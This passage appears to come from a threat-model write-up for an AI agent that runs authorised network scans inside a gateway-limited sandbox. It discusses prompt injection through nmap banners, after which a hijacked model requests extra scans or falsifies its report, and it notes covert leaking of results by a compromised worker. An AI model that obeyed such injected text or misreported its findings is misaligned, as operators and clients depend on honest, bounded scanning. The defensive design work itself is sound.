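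A separate limit covers the whole job, since one scan can lead to hundreds more. The orchestrator allows five scans and a few dollars' worth of model calls. After that, the agent has to report its findings, and the operator can decide whether to allow more.

The orchestrator records each request, and the gateway records each destination and the number of packets. The worker cannot change either log. If someone complains, the operator can check what left her network. She can also compare the two logs after the scan, because traffic that matches no request may mean an attacker has taken over the worker.

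The stop control closes the gateway before destroying the container, so packets stop immediately even if a program in the container does not exit. The client can call a phone number to have the scan stopped, and the agent has its own stop command. The orchestrator also stops the scan automatically if several machines that responded earlier stop responding.

### What happens if the address is wrong

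Suppose the model enters 192.0.3.0/24 instead of 192.0.2.0/24. The interface rejects the request, and if a bug let it through, the gateway would block the packets. Either way, no scan traffic reaches a third party, and the operator loses only a little time.

If the client's letter contains the wrong number, or the operator copies it incorrectly into the scope, every limit enforces the mistake and a stranger may receive 200 probes a second. The operator can reduce this risk by looking up who holds the range and asking the client to confirm it. If the scan starts anyway, the speed limit usually keeps the damage small, and the stop control can end the scan as soon as someone notices.

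### What happens if a name changes its address

Suppose shop.example moves to another hosting company during the scan. Nmap continues to scan the old address because it never received the domain name. If the model requests a scan of the new address, the interface refuses the request until the operator has checked that address.

An attacker who controls the name could also point it at the cloud metadata service or a machine in the operator's office. The comparison with the client's records should catch this, and the gateway blocks those addresses anyway. But another customer may have taken over the old address, and the gateway would still allow scans of it. The report could describe a server that no longer runs the shop, so it should give the address and time of each result.

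### What happens if the output contains hostile text

In the first stage, the target can write almost none of the output. Nmap reports port numbers and their states, and takes the likely name of each service from its own list. If name lookups are turned off, a hostile machine can misreport which ports are open, but it has no obvious place to put text for the model to read.

Version scanning creates that opportunity, because part of a banner can appear in nmap's results. The orchestrator shortens each version description to 80 characters and removes unusual symbols. This won't stop every prompt injection, since a short sentence in plain English can still be an instruction.

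If an injection succeeds, the hijacked model can request more scans of the client's machines, up to the limits, but it cannot run a program or scan anyone else's machines. It can also falsify its report, but the operator can check the report against the stored XML, which the model cannot edit. This check does not catch a false version number that the server itself returned.

### What happens if the scanner has a flaw

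A machine in the range might send a malformed reply that exploits a flaw in nmap and runs the attacker's program in the container. Since the model has no shell there, this is one of the few ways left to take over the worker. Keeping nmap up to date helps against known flaws, and a small virtual machine makes it harder for the attacker to reach the host with a kernel exploit. The attacker might also try to exploit the orchestrator through the XML, so the program that reads it should be simple and well tested.

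### What happens if an attacker controls the worker

An attacker who takes over the first container finds no keys or client files there. He can use raw sockets, but the gateway blocks packets that have forged source addresses, go outside the range or carry data over TCP. If he also controls a machine in the range, he can still leak the scan results to it slowly, for example through the order in which he probes its ports. He can also falsify the results.

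The second container is more useful to him because it can exchange data with the services the first stage found. He could try to guess a password or exploit a known weakness, and a low speed limit would not prevent an attack that needs only a few packets. Clients sometimes configure their firewalls to admit the tester's address, so he may reach services he could not reach from his own computer. The operator can reduce the danger by opening the gateway to one machine at a time and closing it when the version scan of that machine ends.

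### What can still happen to the client's machines

An ordinary scan can also crash one of the client's machines, even without an attacker or a mistake. Nmap's documentation describes this as extremely rare but warns against scanning critical systems unless their owner is prepared for downtime. The gateway cannot prevent such a crash, but the automatic stop may end the scan before it crashes another machine.

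The client therefore has to decide before the scan which machines it can do without for an evening. It should have recent backups and someone available between 18:00 and 22:00 who can restart a server. If nobody can restart a machine safely, the client should exclude it from the scan, along with the ventilation controller.
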